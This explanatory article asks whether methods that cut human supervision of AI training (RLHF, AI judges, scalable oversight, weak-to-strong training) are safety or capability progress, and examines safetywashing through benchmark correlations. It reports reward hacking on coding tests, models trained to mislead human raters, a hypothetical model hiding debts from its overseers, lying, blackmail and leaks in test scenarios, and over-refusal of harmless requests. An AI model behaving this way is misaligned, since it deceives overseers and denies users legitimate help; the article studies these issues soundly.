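# Is training AI with less human supervision safety progress or capability progress?

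## How AI training came to need fewer human judgments

In machine learning, human supervision means the labels, ratings, demonstrations and checks that people supply to train or evaluate an AI system. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 depended on a great deal of it. Researchers have since developed many methods that need less, using other AI models, automatic checkers or the model being trained to do work that people used to do. Some of these researchers work on AI safety. They expect AI systems to become too advanced for people to judge unaided, and think supervision must change if people are to stay in charge. But the same methods also make stronger systems cheaper and faster to build, and it is often unclear whether they contribute more to safety or to capability.

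### Training on human ratings

Training a language model starts with pre-training. Developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer, which is the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

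*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI closed that gap for its model GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the main model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started.

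The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the contractors' choices. Ranking is an efficient way to collect these choices, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

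Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The last step of this training used no new human labels, because a model trained on a sample of the contractors' judgments rated the answers instead. RLHF was therefore already a way to train with fewer human ratings, though people now treat it as the human-heavy baseline.

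### Why ratings run short

Human judgments were never fully consistent. On the fairly ordinary requests in OpenAI's data, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several practical problems. Even a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000, and developers can expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Ratings work best when they are of outputs from the current family of models, so they go out of date quickly. Raters also tend to favour long or flattering answers, and the model learns to produce them.

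Fewer people can rate harder tasks. Crowd workers can label images or sort reviews by mood, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Labs therefore pay professionals. Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

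Having human experts grade a model's outputs quickly becomes expensive. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained two small models, one to write short stories and one to plan experiments in alignment research, using a stronger AI model in place of the human expert. When this stand-in graded every output, getting the best results took up to roughly 100,000 grades. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spent ten minutes on each grade, training one narrow skill this way would cost between six and seven million dollars.

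Spending more money doesn't solve every problem with human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading test and by 18.3% on programming problems. More time might have helped, but anyone who needs thousands of ratings has to limit the time spent on each one.

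Experts with plenty of time also make mistakes when the questions are hard enough. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to be very difficult. The grader had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at these questions as wrong. Physicists who reviewed them attributed 86 of the apparent failures to a defective question or reference answer, four to the grader and eight to the model. Defective questions and answers are likely to be overrepresented among apparent failures, so these proportions don't describe the whole exam. Still, the 86 make up more than two fifths of the 202 physics questions in the set.

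*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with 50 unpublished questions collected from working physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the physicists rechecked those questions, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was correct. All of these questions have one definite answer that somebody can eventually establish. Errors in human judgment would presumably be harder to find where no such answer exists, as with a research plan or a legal strategy.

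Ye and Benton distinguish two kinds of shortage in human judgment that are easy to confuse. In the first, a task is too difficult for any person to judge. In the second, people could judge each output well, but there are too many outputs, and they come too fast.

### What can take the person's place

Methods that need fewer human judgments sort most easily by what does the judging instead.

- A learned model of human ratings, such as the reward model in RLHF, scores new outputs after people have ranked a sample of earlier ones.
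- Another AI's feedback takes the place of the rater's when a language model compares or criticises the outputs.
- An automatic checker, such as a test suite for code or a verifier for mathematical proofs, passes or fails each output by a fixed procedure.
- A weaker model's labels serve as the training data for a stronger model in weak-to-strong training, which is a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI.
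- The model's own consistency can supply the signal, for instance when training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often to the same question.
- An AI researcher, meaning an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments, can take over the work of finding better training methods.

None of these removes people entirely, but people contribute at different points in each. With AI feedback, they can end up contributing very little. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change mathematically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. Any bias in the judge then distorts the target of training, which is why many systems keep some human labels as an anchor. Agreement from a second AI judge is weak reassurance because,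 as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* notes, two models may agree that an answer is balanced when a specialist would say it isn't.

Automatic checkers move the human work to an earlier stage. Code can be tested by running it, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on these workers. A machine then uses the criteria to rate answers that people used to rate one by one. Even where AI agents do the research, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) holds that people must still inspect both the results and the methods.

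### Human labour and human checks

"Less human supervision" can mean that each unit of training takes less human labour, or that people are less able to notice and correct errors.

Suppose a company wants a coding assistant that handles dates properly. An engineer spends four hours writing tests, including one for the date a year after 29 February 2028. The assistant then makes 100,000 attempts, and the tests grade them all without further work from the engineer, so each attempt takes about a seventh of a second of human labour. The engineer still gives up very little control, because anyone on the team can open the file, read what counts as success, notice that no test covers time zones, add one and grade all 100,000 attempts again.

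Now suppose that another language model grades each attempt out of ten. This takes about as little human labour as the first version, since somebody only has to write the grading instructions. But most of the standard is now inside the grading model, where nobody can read it. To find out whether the grader missed a bug, a person has to study the code of each attempt. To correct the grader, the person has to reword the instructions and sample the marks again to see whether they improved. The company therefore loses much of its ability to catch mistakes, which did not happen in the first version.

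Real tests are often worse than the engineer's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject solutions that work, while others check so little that half-finished solutions pass. OpenAI could establish this because people can read the tests. AI agents screened the tasks, then five engineers reviewed each suspect one and found more faults than the agents had. People can also check AI judges, but they can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of the errors while objecting to 10% of the sound verdicts. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for code, but experts who miss more than half of the errors are a weak safeguard.

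Human oversight can also become less effective when the amount of checking stays the same. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment did as much checking after RLHF as before it, but they caught fewer errors. Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee effective oversight if that person sees only finished outputs. For this reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI agents while the agents are working.

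### Strengthening the supervisor or the student

Scalable oversight is one of safety researchers' two main responses to tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help. Its methods make the supervisor stronger. A person might get help from an AI assistant, listen to two copies of a model argue opposite sides, or split a large task into parts small enough to check. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early test in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

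Weak-to-strong training tries to improve what a student model learns from a weak supervisor, without improving the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect that people will be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly. They hope that a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and that flawed labels can bring it out without teaching the model the flaws.

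In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, Ansh argues that strengthening the supervisor and weak-to-strong methods are two approaches to one problem, and that researchers should mix them freely. In one of the post's examples, a human rater asks the model to criticise two answers, chooses between them, and says how confident they are in the choice. The criticism strengthens the supervisor. The developers then use a weak-to-strong method, training the reward model only on the confident choices so that it learns less from the rater's mistakes.

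When scalable oversight works, a person ends up with a judgment and some grounds for it, whereas weak-to-strong training can succeed on a question nobody can answer, with the student model giving a right answer that nobody can confirm. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the weak-to-strong paper, called this a "leap of faith on generalization" in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He said he was not a fan of taking that leap, and suggested using the technique to validate models trained by other methods. Scalable oversight also has a weakness, because splitting up a hard task may leave parts that are still matters of judgment, on which experts disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats how often this happens in alignment research as an open question.

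The term "scalable oversight" sometimes includes weak-to-strong training, as in Anthropic's 2026 work on automated researchers. The narrower sense, which excludes it, is more useful here because it distinguishes improving the supervisor from training a student to make better use of a bad one.

### Why motive cannot classify a method

Labs want all these methods for two reasons. The first is that human ratings are expensive, which is the reason the statistical survey gives for AI feedback. The second is that human oversight would otherwise fail on the hardest tasks, which is why Burns and colleagues propose weak-to-strong training. Often both reasons apply to the same work. Ye and Benton want to train models for alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy, where good supervision is scarce, and their most effective method matched full expert grading on the research-planning task with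 a tenth of the expert grades. A safety team could use this method to spread a few trusted experts over many more outputs, and a product team could use it to get a better writing assistant for less money. The other task in the experiments was writing short stories. Because both teams could run the same training procedure, their reasons for running it don't show whether the method is safety progress or capability progress.

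## What counts as safety progress and what counts as capability progress

One common definition of safety research depends on the researchers' reasons for doing it. Others depend on what changes in the AI system, whether a customer would pay for the change, which dangers it reduces, or what kind of question the researchers asked. The same work often counts as safety research under one definition but not under another.

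### Four cases

The first example is a language model that gets better at following instructions. When a user asks for a 100-word summary of a report with no names in it, the old version writes 200 words and names the chairman, while the new version follows both instructions.

Developers reward another model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and it learns to cheat. If a program is supposed to square numbers and a test checks that it turns 12 into 144, the model writes a program that returns 144 for 12 but can't square any other number. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted to measure. It happens in practice. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". Suppose the developers find a way to make their model stop cheating.

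The next case is debate, an oversight method in which one AI system defends its answer against challenges from another, often a copy of itself, while a person watches. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*, the hope is that someone who can't assess the answer directly can still tell whether the defence succeeded. Suppose debate works, and a model trained on the person's verdicts also gives more accurate answers.

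The last model used to answer every question in the same confident tone. It now attaches a well-calibrated probability to each answer, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be right are right.

### What the researchers intended

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the definition by intention, under which a project counts as safety research if and only if its goal is to make AI systems do less harm. They are mainly concerned with who belongs to the field. They want research on bias and privacy to count alongside research on catastrophes, because the borders of a field affect who gets heard in political debates and what researchers work on. A project's goal may be enough to settle whether it belongs to the field, but a project that aims to reduce harm can still fail to reduce it.

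Intentions are also hard to establish from outside. Riedel and Deibel (2020) had to judge them when compiling the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which collects research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. They included papers whose contents were motivated by concern about the safety of such AI, and excluded any that somebody would probably have written anyway. A machine learning researcher objected that they had listed one paper by Dan Hendrycks but omitted another from the same year with four times as many citations. He thought the main difference was that the listed paper had co-authors at DeepMind, and he warned that judging motivation could mean relying on an organisation's brand.

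The reply was that "motivation" meant the topic was unusually likely to lead to later safety results, whether or not the author was altruistic. So even a list that sorted papers by motive depended on a forecast of their effects.

### What the system tries to do and what it can do

Another approach is to look at the AI system itself. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken. Teaching it about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. If safety progress means alignment progress, it changes what a system tries to do, while capability progress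 changes what the system can do.

The same improvement in behaviour can come from a change in what a model is trying to do or from an increase in its ability. When RLHF taught GPT-3 to answer questions instead of continuing with more questions, it changed what the model was trying to do, to the extent that a text predictor tries to do anything. Teaching a model to keep track of an instruction with twelve conditions adds ability. Either could explain why the coding model cheated, since it may have been unable to write a real program, or it may have cheated even though it could write one.

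A developer could test the model that now admits uncertainty by asking its old version, in a separate conversation, how likely each of its answers is to be right. If those estimates are already good, the later training mostly changed what the model says without being asked. If they are poor, the model had to learn to recognise its own guesses, which is a new ability. Debate fits the definition worst because it first improves the judge, and the model changes only when somebody trains it on the verdicts.

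Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise" and that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. The objective used in training is a poor guide to what the system wants. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but humans want many other things.

Safety work can also remove a model's abilities without changing its motives. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that restricting a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, so people can get round it by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. A hard limit would stop a model from giving detailed help with making a pathogen deadlier, whatever the context. If researchers could reliably erase that knowledge, the model would be safer even if its motives stayed the same. This doesn't contradict Christiano.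 He deliberately set aside measures such as keeping an AI system in a secure box, but he was defining alignment, which is narrower than safety.

### What a buyer would pay for

If capability means anything that makes an AI system more useful to customers, then alignment is part of capability. Customers want systems that do what they ask, and may not care whether a model is better because of its alignment or its knowledge. An Anthropic paper on RLHF, quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, comes close to this view: "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". In the paper's experiments, large models learned to be aligned without losing other skills. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, lost some ability, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

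The same post argues that if a method improves both alignment and capability, developers who want only the most capable system have a reason to adopt it. This is encouraging because it makes the safety method more likely to be used. But even if alignment is part of capability, other parts can improve without it. Buyers value faster chips, for example, but faster chips don't make a model more honest.

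Buyers also pay for what they can notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made people approve more wrong answers without making the model better at its tasks, so a company that relied on those people's opinions would have paid more for no improvement. The coding model, by contrast, may look worse in a sales presentation once it stops cheating, because it openly fails some of the tests it used to pass. A hospital might pay extra for a model that is honest about its uncertainty, but a customer who wants an answer every time may consider that a defect.

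Restrictions can also make a model less useful to buyers. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that most of the performance loss blamed on alignment comes from restrictions on capability, such as safeguards that also refuse harmless requests. This is a conjecture, because developers usually train for both at once and can't easily tell how much each reduces performance. If it is right, buyers would want more work on alignment and less on restrictions.

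### Which risks rise and which fall

Another option is to ask which dangers a piece of work increases and which it reduces, rather than treating safety as a single quantity. Debate might reduce the risk that a model learns the wrong objective from mistaken feedback. It might also make the model easier to sell, which could lead to earlier misuse and push rival companies to hurry. A model that follows instructions better causes fewer accidents through misunderstanding, but it also follows criminals' instructions better.

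Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that impact is a poor basis for sorting research into alignment and capability. He thinks the two terms are useful for describing AI systems but don't transfer well to the research that produces them. One reason is that the effects of research are hard to foresee. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also applied to objects on Earth, and Ngo expects discoveries about neural networks to be as widely useful. Methods for catching a model's errors can also clean up the training data for the next model.

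Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended the development of RLHF. Ngo adds that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far.

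These are good reasons to distrust a forecast but weaker reasons to sort research some other way, because a funder deciding whether to support a debate method still needs to know what effects it will have. Disagreement about the difficulty of alignment also matters less when people estimate the effects on safety and capability separately. A pessimist and an optimist could agree that a method halves the errors in a model's training labels and brings the next model forward by a month, even if they disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Narrow applications research isn't a serious problem for this approach either, because it has only small effects on general capability and safety.

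### What kind of question the research asks

Ngo would rather sort research by what it tries to find out, using two scales. The first runs from a model's average performance to its worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour, especially when the model expects nobody to detect it. The second runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal reasoning, which Ngo calls cognition. Capability research is at the start of both scales and includes engineering work such as making models bigger. Alignment research is at the far end of both and includes theoretical work on how any intelligent agent reasons.

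A reviewer commenting on Ngo's post would replace "worst-case" with "robust". People need a robust method when they can't tolerate even one failure, but a fragile method is good enough when they can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one.

The grid captures differences that the other definitions miss. Cutting the coding model's cheating from 10% of tasks to 1% improves an average, while a team working on the worst case looks for cheating that occurs when the model predicts it won't be caught. Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its results is research on its behaviour, but finding out how the model represents knowledge internally is closer to what Ngo wants.

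The grid doesn't help much, though, with methods of supervising AI systems. Ngo places RLHF one step from the capability corner and scalable oversight in the centre. The question behind a piece of research also doesn't determine how people will use the answer. For example, Ngo lists research on models' internals as alignment work that may advance capability, because engineers can use it to get more capable behaviour out of models.

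Ngo no longer thinks "alignment research" is a term worth rallying behind. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that people who justify research by its expected effects can nearly always find a scenario in which their own project helps. His example is WebGPT, a web-browsing model that became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He remembers a colleague at OpenAI presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

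Ngo now favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding and comes from people of high integrity, which makes the researcher's character part of the definition again. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many of these disputes were about character all along, and that people often want to know "is x a good person for doing this research?" Ngo's warning about self-serving forecasts is a fair reason to trust a team's estimate of its own effects less than one that outsiders can check, but judging the team's character cannot replace estimating those effects.

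### Where the definitions disagree

The table leaves out intention, because its answer is the same in every row: it depends on who did the work and why.

| Case | Property changed | Usefulness to a buyer | Effect on risks | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions better | Safety if the model already had the skill, capability if it had to learn it | Capability | Fewer misunderstandings, easier misuse | Close to capability |
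| Stops cheating on tests | Safety if it could have written real programs, capability if it couldn't | Capability, though test scores may fall | Fewer hidden faults, more work handed to the model | Safety if the research targets cheating that is hard to detect |
| Debate that raises accuracy | Neither until someone trains a model on the verdicts | Capability | Fewer errors in feedback, more data for stronger models | Halfway between |
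| States uncertainty honestly | Safety if it already knew which answers were guesses, capability if it had to learn | Capability for some buyers, a defect for others | Less misplaced trust, wider use in risky work | Closer to safety if the research studies the model's internals |

None of the four is safety progress under every definition. That includes the model that stops cheating, which most people would probably call safer.

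### Systems that people cannot judge

Another objection to debate and other kinds of scalable oversight is that they would help to build systems that people shouldn't build. The forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that people shouldn't aim to build an AI chief executive, a common example in arguments for such oversight. Developers should instead get AI systems to reliably perform simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge using only conventional tools, and there should be broad agreement against anything more ambitious. From this point of view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capability research.

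In a later addition to the post, the author gives more weight to a different problem, which is that the case for safety may be circular. People would call a new system safe because a safe AI assistant had helped them check it, but nobody has yet worked out how to build the first safe assistant. The author would still accept some uses of oversight. For example, people could judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and deploy it only if they found it safe both times.

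The first commenter on the post notes that developers keep training more intelligent models anyway. Without better oversight, they can train those models on complex tasks only by rewarding whatever results they can observe. Suppose a model runs a company and its developers reward it when quarterly profits rise. It can raise profits by improving the product or by hiding debts where the accountants won't look. Raters who see only the profits reward both, so training reinforces errors and tricks that they can't see. The commenter thinks the danger comes from a model being intelligent enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives it that job, so it would be better to stop building such models than to avoid aligning them on complex tasks.

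Another reply is that capability researchers will have strong incentives to develop superhuman training methods, so safety researchers could leave that work to them and focus on narrower problems, such as supervising how a model affects human wellbeing.

Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without the research. If people could agree not to build AI chief executives, better oversight might weaken the agreement by making such systems practical, and the objection would be right. If companies will build them regardless, better oversight reduces their errors. Labs already train models on work that raters are bad at judging, so the reply seems stronger at present. But the reply holds only if the oversight works on the systems that matter. Ngo expects most of this research to be good enough to create training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones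 reliably, which would give developers the capability without the safety.

### Two effects, both measured in amounts

It is more useful to treat safety and capability as two effects of the same method. The safety effect is how much the method reduces the risk of harm from AI systems. The capability effect is how much it expands what people can get AI systems to do, or how much sooner or more cheaply it lets people get them to do it. Both effects are relative to what would have happened without the method, and either can be zero or negative. Erasing a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, could make it safer and less capable. The safety effect may also need a separate estimate for each risk, since the same method can reduce accidents and increase misuse.

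Elicitation (getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has) counts towards the capability effect. In Christiano's terms, the model may have gained no new ability, but people can now do something with it that they couldn't before.

Suppose the coding model attempts 100 tasks. The old version passes the tests on 80, but 20 of those programs are fakes that work only on the tests. After the new training it passes on 65, all with real programs. Its score has fallen by 15 points, but the number of real solutions has risen from 60 to 65, which is a small capability gain. The number of fakes that a user might have installed has fallen from 20 to none, which is a safety gain if those fakes could have done harm. A funder could not learn the size of either gain from the label "alignment research". It is harder to separate such effects statistically across many models, and to decide how much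 of one is worth how much of the other.

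## Safetywashing and the test of correlation with general capability

Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. Suppose a company trains a model twice the size of its last one but otherwise the same. The new model knows more, so it scores higher on a test of common misconceptions, and the company announces that its models have become more truthful. The higher score is real, but it came from an increase in size that the company would have made anyway, not from any additional work on safety.

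Safetywashing can be deliberate, as when a publicity department reports only the safety tests on which any bigger model would do well. It can also be accidental, as when researchers rely on a measure that rises with almost every kind of improvement. The accidental kind may be harder to stop because nobody is trying to mislead.

### Where the term came from

Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Scholl modelled it on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. One example was a start-up that planned to train AI systems to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The word is probably older than the post, because a reader replied that people working on AI ethics had used it in 2018.

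A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it is hard to show a company is doing AI safety wrong because nobody knows the correct approach, whereas anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions. The commenter also disputed the post's example of companies that talk about safety when they only mean that a model isn't biased or hateful, arguing that developers who want harmless AI in the future have some reason to make it harmless now.

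Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to supply part of the missing measure in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. They could not measure safety itself, but they could check whether models' scores on a safety test simply follow their general capability. They thought safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work. That assumption can lead to safetywashing even when nobody intends to mislead.

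### How the test works

Ren and colleagues began with two tables of scores, one for 26 chat models and one for 27 base models, which have had only pre-training. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

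They then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model, using a technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weights w₁ to w₁₂, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted total differs most from model to model. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, then:

capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so this total works much like an overall grade. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among chat models and 78% among base models. The chat models' totals ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

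In the last step, the researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, then calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers also compared each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train each model, and the results were broadly similar.

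Five invented models show how this works. The misconceptions test counts how many popular myths a model avoids repeating. The jailbreak test counts how often it refuses harmful requests from users trying to get around its safety training.

| Model | Capabilities score | Misconceptions test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 | 31 | 62 |
| B | −0.9 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 0.2 | 42 | 55 |
| D | 1.0 | 58 | 71 |
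| E | 1.8 | 70 | 66 |

With n models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the misconceptions test only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test the differences are 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1.

A company that replaced model C with model E could announce a 28-point improvement in truthfulness without having worked on truthfulness. Replacing a model wouldn't reliably improve the company's score on the jailbreak test, since switching from B to E would lower that score by 14 points.

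Rankings don't show how large the differences are. If the five models had scored between 70.1 and 70.5 on the misconceptions test, the correlation could still have been 0.9, but there would have been little improvement to report. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at how steeply a safety score rises with capability.

### What the 2024 study found

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

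| Type of benchmark | Correlation with the capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Human preference between answers | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Question sets for scalable oversight experiments | QuALITY 0.89, GPQA 0.78 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Resistance to altered or misleading text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
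| Social bias | Discrim-Eval 0.33, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43, depending on the attack |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

The more capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but behaved worse in the games and flattered users more. They also scored higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. So a more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall, even if it scores better on half of the safety tests.

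Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving general capability, but their results need careful reading. The correlations in the table are based on how well models answer the difficult questions in GPQA and QuALITY on their own. An oversight experiment measures something else, such as how much an AI assistant helps people judge the answers. A set of questions can be a pure capability test and still be good material for that experiment. The correlations do show that a lab shouldn't present a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight.

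How researchers score a test can matter as much as what it tests. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is in its simplest form the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a weak model gives each answer a 60% chance of being right and 60% are right, while a strong model gives each a 90% chance and 90% are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the weak model's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the strong model's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the strong model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

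Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores among chat models. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure that compares only stated confidence with the actual success rate. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since accuracy may then stay the same, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

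The models and many of the tests in the 2024 study are now old. The largest newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. The relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those tests. The broad pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024.

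Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that developers, including Google DeepMind, were reporting the easier half of BBQ, in which the passage gives the answer, as a safety result. BBQ's creators had included that half only for comparison.

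Newer tests of what models are inclined to do give quite different results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It first puts a model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. A model that contradicts its own belief is lying, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, training computation correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty.

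*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions when working as agents. Its safety measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of the ratings and among the models most prone to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much less prone to it.

Correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first saw a clear trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The invented example above has only five models, and two unrelated rankings of five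 would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

With more models, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. After they added newer models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to 0.34, although chance could explain both changes. The jailbreak correlation still counts as low by the 2024 standard, but neither its exact value nor its sign is reliable.

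Safety benchmarks also differ in how they rank models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying "safety" score explained 47% of the differences between models, while three separate scores, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of potential harm in context, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so good performance on one kind of test was negatively correlated with good performance on the other (−0.67 to −0.77). A developer could therefore raise a model's score on one safety benchmark by making it refuse more, while lowering its score on another.

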